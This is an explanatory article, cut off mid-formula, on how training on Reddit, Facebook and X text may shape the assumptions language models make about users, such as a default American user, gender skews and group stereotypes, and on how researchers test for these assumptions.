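# What language models assume about people after training on social media discussions, and how to detect it

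## How social media discussions enter training, and what they could teach a model about people

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with extra training in answering people. Suppose someone asks one of them: "My landlord is raising my rent by 15 percent. What can I do?" The question omits most of what a good answer depends on. The law on rent increases differs by country and often by city, and the asker has named neither. The landlord may be greedy or passing on a tax bill. The asker may want a legal procedure or mostly sympathy. A chatbot that answers without asking for these details has to guess them. If its reply begins with "check your state's tenant laws", it has probably assumed that the asker lives in the United States.

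An implicit assumption is something a model treats as true of a person although nobody stated it, and which changes its answer. When nothing at all has been said about the person, it is a default assumption, and the American tenant is an example. A stereotype is a trait that a model expects of a person because of the group they belong to. ("Assume" is shorthand here for a pattern in a model's answers. It implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs.)

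People talk a lot about their landlords, bosses and in-laws on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, a collection of forums called subreddits where users vote each other's posts up or down. Developers have trained models on some of this talk, so it is a plausible source of the models' expectations about people. But evidence that a model makes an assumption often has no bearing on whether the model learned it from social media.

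### From predicting text to expecting things of people

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers split documents into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. It does this by minimizing the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to that token.

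That rule pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training data. If one continuation follows an opening in a fraction p of cases and another follows it in the rest, a model that assigns probability q to the first has an average loss of −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 online threads about rent go on to give advice that fits American law, and nothing in the opening post distinguishes them from the other 40. A model that predicts well will assign a probability of 60 percent to advice that fits American law.

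A model that matches its training text gives a 60 percent probability to a continuation that appears there 60 percent of the time, but a chatbot has to give one answer. If its software always picks the most likely continuation, that 60 percent becomes 100 percent in the answers. Developers usually add some randomness through a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 1 the 60 percent stays the same, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 69 percent. A modest majority in the training text can therefore become almost a rule in the output without anyone intending it.

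A language model learns what tends to follow from the preceding text, rather than learning a single average person. Guesses about a writer help to predict the writer's next words, so pretraining rewards a model for picking up clues to age, region or mood. For example, any decent chatbot will give British advice to a tenant who writes "flat" and "council tax". When the text gives no more clues, the model falls back on default assumptions.

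Post-training is the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. People or other models write answers for the model to imitate, then compare the model's own attempts, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This can weaken an assumption from pretraining, for instance if raters reward the chatbot for asking where the tenant lives. It can also create an assumption that didn't come from any forum, as when raters prefer answers that comfort them and the model learns to give comfort.

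Social media text can also enter at this stage. Researchers at Stanford University built a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, from about 385,000 comparisons between replies on 18 subreddits, including a legal advice forum. They counted a reply as better if it had a higher score despite being posted no earlier than the other. A model trained on such comparisons learns what Reddit's voters like rather than how its users write.

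### What companies have disclosed about the supply

Reddit users influenced well-known language models before those models were trained on much of what the users wrote. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers wanted to train it on web pages that people had found worth reading, but sorting a whole crawl of the web by hand would have been too expensive. So they collected the pages behind every outbound Reddit link that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of upvotes against downvotes, which gave them about 8 million documents. GPT-2 therefore learned mostly from articles and blog posts that Reddit users had linked to and liked, rather than from the users' own comments.

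Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported that multilingual social media conversations made up 50 percent of the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a 2022 Google model. They did not break this figure down by platform.

Both cases are old, and it would be a mistake to assume the 50 percent figure applies to any current model. Developers have also become less open about their training data. Google's report on PaLM 2, a year later, listed "conversational data" among the sources but didn't give its share. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. The developers of the leading chatbots of late 2026 have not disclosed how much of the pretraining data is text from Reddit, Facebook or X.

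The public does have a record of licenses. Reuters' *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* (2024) reported that Google's contract was worth about $60 million a year, citing one person familiar with it. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* confirmed that the company had gained access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts to other companies' software in structured form as they appear. Google said this would help it to "display, train on, and otherwise use" the content. It added that its use of openly crawlable pages, including for training, would not change, so the license supplemented whatever Google was already collecting.

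OpenAI's deal with Reddit followed in May 2024. In their joint announcement, OpenAI (2024) and Reddit said they would bring Reddit content into ChatGPT through the same interface, but they did not mention training. Fortune (2024) reported that the deal allows OpenAI to train on the data and that the financial terms were undisclosed.

The word "display" matters when tracing an assumption to its source, because a chatbot with live access to Reddit can look up a thread about rent increases while composing its answer. If the answer assumes the landlord is a crook, that assumption may come from the thread rather than from pretraining.

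By the summer of 2026 the Google license was close to expiring. Quartz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit had internally discussed cutting off Google's access for training while the two companies talked about renewal. Reddit complained that it was losing visitors to Google's AI-written search answers. It did not announce a new agreement on July 30, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to comment on the status of any, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). In October MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) indicated that the existing contracts would stand. So both licenses seem to have been in force in the autumn of 2026, with Google's future terms unsettled.

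Outsiders can't work out from Reddit's revenue how many Reddit tokens a model was trained on, or how many times it went over them. Quartz put Reddit's licensing revenue at $39 million for the first quarter of 2026. That looks like an upper limit, because Reddit's total revenue that quarter was $663 million and Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, records $625 million from advertising, which leaves about the same amount for all other revenue. Revenue outside advertising had reached $48 million by the third quarter.

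Reddit is restricting open access to its posts. MediaPost reported that Reddit would retire its RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new posts) in November 2026 and end access to its older public data interface in March 2027. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reported that Reddit also planned to test showing posts only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping (automatically copying pages in bulk). In *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*, ykevinzhang (2026) sees Reddit as following other social networks. Independent researchers who want to train a model on recent Reddit posts to see how the posts change it will probably need Reddit's permission or an old archive.

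Some companies may have taken the text without a license. Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped its posts to train the chatbot. The five claims include breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Her order settles where the case will be heard. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. No court has ruled on what Claude learned from Reddit. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers Askell, Bai and colleagues describe training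 experimental models on comparisons drawn from Reddit and other sites, as a first step toward learning human preferences.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, needs no license to use data from its own platforms. In September 2023 it said it had trained its new AI features partly on public posts from both, including text and photos, but had left out private posts and private messages between friends and family. Meta said it used no data from its products to train Llama 2, released two months earlier. Its documentation for Llama 4, released in 2025, listed public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant among the training data. Meta did not say what share of the data came from each source. Much of the discussion on Facebook takes place in private groups, so public posts may be a poor sample of it.

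X has the closest tie to a single developer, since xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, bought it in March 2025. X says it may use users' public posts to train Grok and lets them opt out. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using European users' posts collected between May 7 and August 1 of that year. In 2025, it changed its developer terms to forbid others from training large models on X content. X posts could therefore make up a larger share of Grok's training data than of its competitors', but xAI has not published the figure.

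### Three filters between people and text

Even a model trained on every public post would have an unrepresentative sample of people, partly because of who uses each platform. Three other filters skew the sample further among those users.

A small minority of users does most of the writing. In 2019 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 percent of all tweets from American adults. The median user tweeted twice a month. On average, a member of the most active tenth wrote 36 times as much as a member of the other nine tenths (80/10 against 20/90). Pretraining weights text by the number of tokens rather than the number of people who wrote it, so each of these active users counts about 36 times as much in the result. Removing duplicates reduces the imbalance only for people who post the same text repeatedly. Whether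 the imbalance affects a given assumption depends on whether heavy and light posters differ on that point, and for many assumptions nobody has measured this.

Votes and rankings then favor some of what those people write. The 3-karma threshold for GPT-2 was one such filter, used deliberately as a sign of quality. Votes are a noisy sign because a high score is partly the result of chance early votes that attract more. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment with 101,281 comments on a news discussion site, giving some of them a single upvote at random as soon as they appeared. The first person to see such a comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average.

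Some kinds of wording also get more attention than others. Brady, Wills and colleagues studied about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. How much this skew in attention affects a model depends on how the developer collected the text. A crawler that copies what a page displays will miss many comments that downvotes have pushed out of view, while a structured feed can include them along with their scores.

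The remaining filter is people's choice of what to post about. They usually post when something has happened, and tenants rarely start a thread to say that their rent stayed the same. Linguists call this reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) pointed out that text from the web mentions people being murdered more often than people inhaling. Good figures for how much this skews social media are harder to find, but invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 2 percent of landlords act in bad faith, and 30 percent of their tenants post about it, compared with 0.5 percent of other tenants. Tenants who post about bad-faith landlords then make up 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 of all tenants, and those who post about other landlords make up 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049, so 55 percent of the threads concern a bad-faith landlord. A model could predict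 those threads perfectly and still overestimate the share of landlords who act in bad faith by a factor of more than 25.

People who ask a chatbot about their landlord are also self-selected, and they may resemble people who post about landlords more than they resemble tenants in general. If so, the forum's 55 percent might be a better guess for them than the population's 2 percent. But the two groups probably differ a good deal, because asking a chatbot is private and takes seconds, while writing a post for strangers takes some effort and a grievance worth telling. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth for chatbot users requires measurement.

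### What a model might have picked up

The table lists the main assumptions that the features described so far could teach a model. These are hypotheses, and nearly all of them could have come from somewhere else, so the table gives both the feature of social media text that could produce each one and another possible source.

| Candidate assumption | Feature of social media text that could produce it | Rival source |
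|---|---|---|
| The default person: a user who gives no details lives in the United States, for example | A few countries and age groups write most of the posts, and people seldom state what they share with their readers | English-language news and websites; where the raters live |
| Group traits: members of a group share some characteristic | Users talk about a group when few of its members are present, and jokes and complaints repeat the same trait | Fiction, news, older books |
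| Political views: a person holds, or a sensible answer reflects, a certain politics | Communities sort by political outlook, and votes bury dissent | News; raters' opinions; company rules on political answers |
| The speaker's dialect or gender: the same words mean something else from a different speaker | Dialects and mentions of gender cluster in certain topics, and other users respond to them differently | Edited text, where dialect often marks a minor or comic character |
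| Bad motives: a person means harm or is acting in bad faith | People post about conflicts, and commenters guess at motives from one side's account | Post-training that teaches a model to refuse suspicious requests |
| Irrationality: people choose badly | Blunders make good stories and attract mockery | Popular books on psychology and economics |
| A wish for reassurance: a person with a problem wants affirmation | Support forums answer distress with comfort, and votes reward it | Raters who prefer agreeable answers |

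Plausible stories about the data are easy to invent, and for several rows an equally plausible story predicts the opposite effect. People who describe a decision online often supply tidy reasons for it afterward, so a model that learned from those accounts might expect people to be more rational than they are. Reddit's support groups could make a model more reassuring, but Reddit also has a very large forum, r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe a quarrel and strangers tell them, often bluntly, whether they were in the wrong. More Reddit text could therefore, in principle, make a model less comforting.

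### Two kinds of evidence

Researchers can test whether a body of text causes an assumption by training copies of one model on different texts and comparing the copies. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so they mostly rely on further training, which means continuing to train an existing model on a chosen body of text. One copy might get a hundred million words of Reddit comments and another the same amount of news, with every other setting held equal. If only the Reddit copy starts to assume that landlords are dishonest, something in the Reddit text caused the change.

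If one copy of a model is trained further on Reddit comments and another on news articles, the cause of any difference between them may stay unclear. Reddit comments are shorter and angrier than news articles and cover different subjects, so the difference could come from topic or tone rather than from what the users believe about people. The copies also see only one kind of text in this last stage of training, while a commercial model gets an unknown share of that text mixed with everything else, then goes through post-training that may hide or reverse the effect. A controlled training experiment can therefore show that a kind of text can produce an assumption, but not that it did so in ChatGPT.

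In an audit of a finished model, researchers take the model as its developer released it and test how it treats people. This is the better way to learn what users encounter, including the effects of post-training. An audit can show an assumption but seldom its source, because the auditor sees only the combined result of all the training, and the developer usually hasn't disclosed what went into it. An auditor who finds that a chatbot assumes tenants are American can't tell how much of that assumption came from Reddit and how much from American newspapers or American raters. Turning off the chatbot's web search at least rules out the influence of a thread it has just retrieved.

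Both kinds of study often use matched-pair tests and probes. A matched-pair test gives a model two inputs that differ only in one detail about a person and compares the answers. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to predict some property, such as how old the model assumes its user is. Anyone who can send questions to a commercial chatbot can run a matched-pair test on it. For example, a tester could send the rent question from a tenant who mentions being a nurse and from one who mentions being a student, repeat each version many times because answers vary between runs, and check whether the advice changes. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most leading chatbots.

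## The person a model assumes when none is described

The typical user of a platform is a reasonable first guess at the default person a model would learn from it. Reddit, Facebook and X have quite different typical users.

### Who uses each platform

*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,022 American adults from the first half of that year. Of those surveyed, 71 percent used Facebook and 26 percent used Reddit. Women were more likely than men to use Facebook, and men were more likely to use Reddit and X. About 40 percent of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people with no more than a high school education.

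These figures give the share of each group that uses a platform. The person a model assumes by default depends instead on the share of a platform's users who belong to each group. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) has the closest breakdown, but it covers only people who regularly get news on each site. The last column of the table gives rounded figures for all American adults.

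| Share who are | Reddit | Facebook | X | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 40% | 67% | about 49% |
| Under 30 | 39% | 21% | 35% | about 20% |
| 65 or older | 2% | 16% | 9% | about 22% |
| College graduates | 41% | 26% | 36% | about 35% |
| Republican or leaning that way | 34% | 50% | 56% | a little under half |
| Democratic or leaning that way | 63% | 46% | 42% | a little under half |

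News readers may differ from other users, but the larger survey allows a rough check. In that survey, 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats used X. If the two parties are about the same size, Republicans make up 24/43, or 56 percent, of X's partisan users, which agrees with the table. If 35 percent of adults are graduates, and 40 percent of graduates and 26 percent of all adults use Reddit, then graduates make up 0.35 × 0.40 / 0.26, or about 54 percent, of Reddit's users, so the table probably understates how educated they are.

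If a model fills in each missing trait with the most likely value, it will describe a Reddit user as a man under 50 who leans Democratic and may well have a degree. It will describe a Facebook user as a woman in her thirties or forties without a degree, who could lean toward either party, and an X user as a man under 50 who leans Republican. Such a combination of traits can describe a minority of users even when each trait is the most likely one. If sex, age and party were independent, men under 50 who lean Democratic would be 0.67 × 0.85 × 0.63, or 36 percent, of Reddit's American news readers.

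The person a model assumes also depends on when the text was written. Two years before the 2025 survey, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X, so old tweets would suggest a different voter than this year's posts.

Country is harder to determine. The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025) reported that 51.6 million of Reddit's 116 million daily users, or 44 percent, were in the United States. A year later the total was 130.3 million. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reported that the number of American users had fallen 5 percent in a quarter while the number elsewhere had risen 3 percent and the total had stayed flat. For those changes to cancel out, Reddit must have had about five users abroad for every three in the United States before the shift. That implies an American share of about 36 percent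 by the autumn of 2026, give or take six points because the reported figures are rounded.

Americans may still write a larger share of the text than that. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit called machine translation into 30 languages a major driver of its growth abroad. Someone in Lyon who reads a translated American thread adds to the audience without adding any French text. Americans make up a smaller share of users on Facebook and X. About a tenth of Facebook's daily users were in the United States and Canada at the end of 2023, according to Meta's last regional breakdown. At Twitter, 17 percent of daily users were in the United States, according to its last quarterly report before Elon Musk took it private in 2022. The American share of posts in English is surely higher on both.

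### Country and culture

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about topics such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, with no hint of a country. They gave each prompt to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, in English and in Chinese. They also varied the system prompt, which is the instruction a developer places before the user's message. A bilingual annotator labeled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it.

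When the system prompt demanded a single best answer, 74.5 percent of the English answers used American rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers used China's. All seven models leaned the same way, including the three from Chinese developers. Without that demand, English answers often compared several countries or stayed general, so ordinary users probably get a silently American answer less often than the 74.5 percent figure suggests. Wang and Suresh also set the temperature at 0.1, which turns a 60 to 40 lean between two words into about 98 to 2. This makes a lean easier to detect, but the resulting percentages are a poor estimate of how often users encounter it.

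The United States has more native English speakers than any other country, so a model that assumes an English-speaking user is American might just be making a good guess. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Location Not Found* by also asking questions in other languages. Their test set, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as when the tax year ends, in 12 languages, with the correct answers for 49 places. They gave the questions to 32 models with no further instructions.

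Counting American answers takes some care, because a model that gives an American answer may also be right about the user's own country. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the coincidences:

B = P(observed) − P(expected)

P(observed) is the share of questions where the reply includes the American answer, and P(expected) is the share of correct local answers that match it. Across the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the American answer 50 percent of the time, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average B was 0.24. B ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

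Many of these replies were only partly wrong. The most common pattern, in 17.5 percent of responses, was a correct local answer with the American one added for no reason. In 6.5 percent, the American answer replaced the local one. Because any mention of the American answer counts, a model that writes long answers covering several countries will tend to score higher than one that writes short answers.

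The American lean also appears in questions about values, which have no correct answer. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with those of American and Chinese respondents on a questionnaire about moral judgments and on the World Values Survey. The models' answers were closer to the Americans'. The resemblance was weaker when the prompt was in Chinese, when the model was told to answer as someone from China, or when the model's developer was Chinese.

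The default person can resemble Americans more than Chinese or Saudis without closely resembling Americans. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested JEV, a system that answers survey questions either as an assigned persona or with no persona. On a line running from its American personas at 0 to its Saudi personas at 1, its answers without a persona fell near the American end, at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. But in English, where the line was about 100 index points long, those answers were 61.5 points away from the American personas. Nearly all of that distance was to one side of the line, so the default person's values matched neither group's.

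### Counting the defaults in one question

Suppose someone asks, "How much of my savings is safe if my bank goes under?" A model that assumes the person is American will answer that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guarantees $250,000 per depositor at each bank. In the European Union the guarantee is €100,000, so an Irish saver with €200,000 in one bank who relied on the American figure would leave half of it unprotected. The error would matter less for an Australian, because Australia's scheme covers 250,000 Australian dollars.

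*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people looking for information, has a scoring rule that penalizes an answer for treating American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as the norm when the question contains no clue to a country. The rule exempts an answer that prominently says it applies to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

To measure the default, a tester could write ten wordings of the savings question and run each ten times, each time in a new conversation with web search and memory off. Repeating a single wording would show only how much the answers vary for that wording. The tester would then sort the answers using a version of Wang and Suresh's categories, with WildSEEK's exemption added. The counts here are invented.

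| What the answer does | Answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Uses American rules without saying so | 58 |
| Uses American rules and says so clearly | 17 |
| Uses another single country's rules | 3 |
| Compares several countries | 12 |
| Stays general | 6 |
| Asks where the user lives | 4 |

In 58 of the 100 answers, the model assumes the United States without saying so. The standard error of this 58 percent rate is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 points, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 48 to 68 percent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers to the same wording resemble each other. Among the 78 answers that choose one country, 75 (96 percent) choose the United States. A tester should report both percentages, because a developer could sharply reduce the first by teaching the model to state which country it means, without changing the second.

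### Gender and other blanks

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared what models answer about gender with what they write. The researchers asked models to estimate whether men or women typically fill a role, such as medical doctor, in a given country. They took the wording of the roles from a survey of people and scored each reply from −2 to +2. The models' answers reproduced each country's pattern, but the characters skewed male when the models generated media in the local language. So a model can give a good estimate of how many doctors are women and still not use it when it invents a doctor. Grammar could explain part of the skew in languages where the masculine form is the traditional generic one, but Swahili, one of the languages in the study, doesn't mark gender that way.

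English lets a model leave a person's gender unstated, and ChatGPT seems to do so. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) collected 40 stories for each of four kinds of main character: a man, a woman, a non-binary person and simply "a person". Characters without gendered pronouns got neutral names such as Alex, and the stories that left gender open were noticeably more generic. A test that counts only "he" and "she" would miss this.

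The same counting would work for assumptions about family, wealth and disability. A tester could ask for a weekend plan for "my family" a hundred times and count how many plans need two parents, a car, money for tickets or a child who can walk. These studies don't include such a test, so it's unclear how strong those assumptions are.

### The male preference in tweets

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, looked for a gender skew in both social media text and the models trained on it. They used English tweets from 2020 to 2022 and a series of models that an earlier team, which included Camacho-Collados, had trained on them, updating the model every three months. The models descend from RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that fills in a missing word rather than continuing a text. Before the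 analysis, Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates and everything by the most active 1 percent of posters, assuming that many were bots.

They report a steady "preference" for male over female in the tweets, which is easy to misread. They took the 50 most popular male and 50 most popular female baby names in American records, found tweets containing them, and had another model classify each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The score for each group is:

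100 × negative / (positive + negative)

Male names scored below 35 throughout, which means fewer than 0.54 negative tweets for every positive one. Female names scored above 55 throughout, which means more than 1.22. "Preference" here means that tweets mentioning men's names were more often positive.

The score does not show that men appear more often in the tweets, or that a model would assume an undescribed person is male. It may not even show hostility to women, since a tweet sympathizing with a woman someone has attacked would probably count as negative.

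The gap didn't carry over clearly to the models either. Zhou and colleagues ran two standard tests of whether a model rates stereotyped sentences as more likely than their opposites, with 50 as the neutral score. On gender, the models averaged 48.6 on one test and 58.0 on the other, so the results point in opposite directions. The overall bias scores barely changed over the two years. The study also had no comparison model trained on other recent text, so it can't show what the tweets added to what RoBERTa had already learned.

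### Is a default just a sensible guess?

If a model has to answer for one country and can't ask where the user lives, it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common country among people who ask that question. Say that 60 of every 100 people who ask the savings question are American and 40 are Irish. Always giving the American answer is right for 60 of them. Guessing at random in those proportions, for the sake of fairness, is right for only 52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

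When a model always assumes the same kind of person, its errors always affect the same users. If it assumes everyone is American, an Irish user who asks ten questions about banks, taxes and rent gets no answers that apply, while all ten apply to an American. Random errors would give everyone a reason to double-check, but with a fixed default, the users who match it learn to trust the chatbot. They are also the people most likely to be building and testing it.

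Base rates don't justify much of what the tests found. Few people who ask in Indonesian about the drinking age are in the United States. Base rates are a better defense within a single language, where Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favor places with larger populations, as a sensible guesser would. Even then, a chatbot seldom has to choose between two guesses, because it can add a sentence asking which country the user means or saying which one its answer covers.

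Asking first is a worse idea when someone is in danger. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested how chatbots respond to mental health crises and found that they often gave generic or American contact details, even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. A chatbot reply from February 2026, reproduced in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), handles the problem better. It tells the user to call the local emergency number if they might act on the urge, gives the 988 crisis line for people in the United States, and offers to find the right number for anyone who names another country.

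The argument is different for fiction because an invented doctor has no true gender for the model to get wrong. The base rate applies instead to the whole set of stories. If 60 percent of a country's doctors are men, a model that always picks the more likely gender will never write a woman doctor.

### How much of this comes from social media

So far, very little of a model's default picture of a person can be traced to social media discussions. Other sources lean the same way. English accounts for more than 40 percent of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use, and about four in five biographies on English Wikipedia are of men. A model might well have learned to assume that a person is American or male without seeing any social media posts.

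Some of the American default seems to arise after pretraining. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and the tuned versions showed significantly more American bias. This suggests that the example answers and raters used in post-training contribute to the bias, though tuning might also bring out a bias that pretraining had already created. Tuned models may also mention more countries per answer, which this measure would count as bias.

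A better test would use the differences between the platforms. Researchers could further train copies of one model on equal amounts of Reddit, Facebook and X text about the same topics, then ask each copy for a hundred stories about an undescribed person. If a platform's typical user shapes the default person, the Facebook copy should write about women more often than the other two. If all three copies write about the same kind of person, the default probably came from somewhere else. The test would reveal less about the default person's country, because the English text on all three platforms may be mostly American.

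## Stereotypes of groups: one model trained on six online communities

Wald and Pfahler (2023) ran a small experiment of this design on stereotypes in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*. They further trained six copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on text from a different online community. GPT-Neo 1.3B is an open model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. They then compared what the copies and the original model wrote about 15 groups of people.

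Four of the collections came from Reddit. One had two months of posts from WallStreetBets, where people discuss stock and option trading, and another had a month of posts from cryptocurrency subreddits. The third came from NoNewNormal, a now-banned subreddit for opponents of pandemic restrictions, and the fourth had posts from across Reddit that mentioned COVID. The other two collections came from Ummah, a Muslim forum, and ChristianChat, a Christian one. Each collection provided between 1.5 and 2.8 million training examples, each pairing a post with one reply.

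Wald and Pfahler trained each copy on its forum's text for only two passes. When they tried more, the copies tended to write about their forum's favorite subjects regardless of the prompt. The WallStreetBets copy had some of this problem even after two passes, and nearly all of its replies contained abuse or dealt with banning someone from Reddit.

### Scoring 93,100 replies

The 266 prompts came from six templates, such as "What is your opinion on XYZ?" and "My friends are XYZ", with a word for a group in place of XYZ. Each of the seven models answered every prompt 50 times, for a total of 13,300 replies per model and 93,100 in all.

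Two programs scored the replies. VADER looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and combines their values into a sentiment score from −1 to +1. Detoxify estimates how abusive or disrespectful a reply is, from 0 to 1. Wald and Pfahler averaged the scores for each group and called a model biased if comparable groups had different averages.

By that definition, GPT-Neo was biased before it saw any of the six collections. Its average sentiment was 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people, a gap of 0.420. To find out what a community's text changed, we have to subtract the original model's gap from the copy's:

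change = (A − B in the copy) − (A − B in the original)

Here A and B are the average sentiment scores for two groups. The table shows this for two pairs of groups, using Wald and Pfahler's averages.

| Model | Rich minus poor | Change | Christian minus Muslim | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 0.420 | | 0.130 | |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.086 | −0.334 | 0.038 | −0.092 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.175 | −0.245 | 0.007 | −0.123 |
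| COVID | 0.265 | −0.155 | 0.025 | −0.105 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.174 | −0.246 | 0.137 | +0.007 |
| Ummah | 0.115 | −0.305 | 0.031 | −0.099 |
| ChristianChat | 0.129 | −0.291 | 0.236 | +0.106 |

The rich-poor gap shrank in all six trained copies. In the WallStreetBets copy it was 0.175, much smaller than in the original model. Someone who tested only that copy might conclude that day traders had taught it to look down on the poor, when the gap may be left over from the original. A gap in a trained copy is therefore weak evidence that the copy absorbed anything from its community.

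The scores are also not enough to conclude that these communities taught the model to respect poor people. VADER counts "poor" as a negative word and "rich" as a positive one, so merely repeating the word from the prompt changes a reply's score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that repeating "poor" lowers the score by 0.4 and repeating "rich" raises it by 0.4. If half of the replies repeat the word, the gap is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even if no reply expresses contempt. If further training makes the model go off topic, so that only one reply in ten repeats the word, the gap falls to 0.08. This alone could explain the difference between the original and the cryptocurrency copy.

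Off-topic replies should shrink gaps, so a gap that grows is harder to explain this way. In the ChristianChat copy, the Christian-Muslim gap nearly doubled, while several other gaps shrank (the gap between women and men, for instance, went from 0.083 to 0.018). Almost all of the growth in the Christian-Muslim gap came from a drop in the average for replies about Muslims, from 0.170 to 0.080.

The other five copies also had further training on forum text, so they provide a second comparison. Their Christian-Muslim gaps average 0.048, which is 0.188 below ChristianChat's.

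Wald and Pfahler report averages without error margins, so I can only estimate roughly whether these differences exceed chance. Their list has 91 keywords for 266 prompts, or about three prompts per keyword. The two keywords for Christians and three for Muslims therefore give roughly 300 and 450 replies. If the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, the standard error of one model's gap is √(0.25/300 + 0.25/450), or about 0.037. Allowing for error on both sides of each comparison, the growth of 0.106 is about two standard errors from zero, and the difference of 0.188 from the other copies is between four and five. The true uncertainty is larger, because replies to the same prompt resemble each other and Wald and Pfahler trained each copy only once.

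ChristianChat's text probably made the model's replies about Muslims more negative relative to those about Christians. It is less clear what in the text caused this. Posts that insult Muslims would have this effect, but posts about wars and persecution in Muslim countries might too.

Subtracting the original's gap changes some of the other results too. Wald and Pfahler describe the ChristianChat copy as significantly biased against gay people, whose average of 0.129 was among its lowest. But its gap between straight and gay people was 0.058, smaller than the original's 0.084. The subtraction also shows a shift against Asian people in the NoNewNormal copy, which scored Asian and white people almost equally, while the original scored Asian people 0.092 higher. All the other copies still scored Asian people higher than white people. The shift plausibly came from the subreddit's anger about a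 pandemic that began in China.

### When the scores mislead

Wald and Pfahler warn that several of their keywords may distort the results. Detoxify rates the word "gay" as severely toxic, which could explain why replies about gay people had the highest average toxicity of the 15 groups in every model, including the original. "Bi", one of the words for bisexual people, has other meanings, so some of the surprisingly positive replies to it may not be about sexuality.

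A reply can also be insulting and still get a positive sentiment score. Asked for an opinion on women, the WallStreetBets copy used a slur for disabled people to call women stupid. That reply scored 0.826 on toxicity but +0.649 on sentiment, which is strongly positive. The same copy had a higher average sentiment for Jewish people than for Christians or Muslims, yet its replies about Jewish people scored higher than any other copy's on a Detoxify label for identity attacks. Using only one of these scores would have led to the wrong conclusion about that copy.

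### Word associations and swapped names

Two other methods avoid scoring whole replies. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, looked for associations in the text of single subreddits. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. For each word w they computed:

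bias(w) = cos(w, c₁) − cos(w, c₂)

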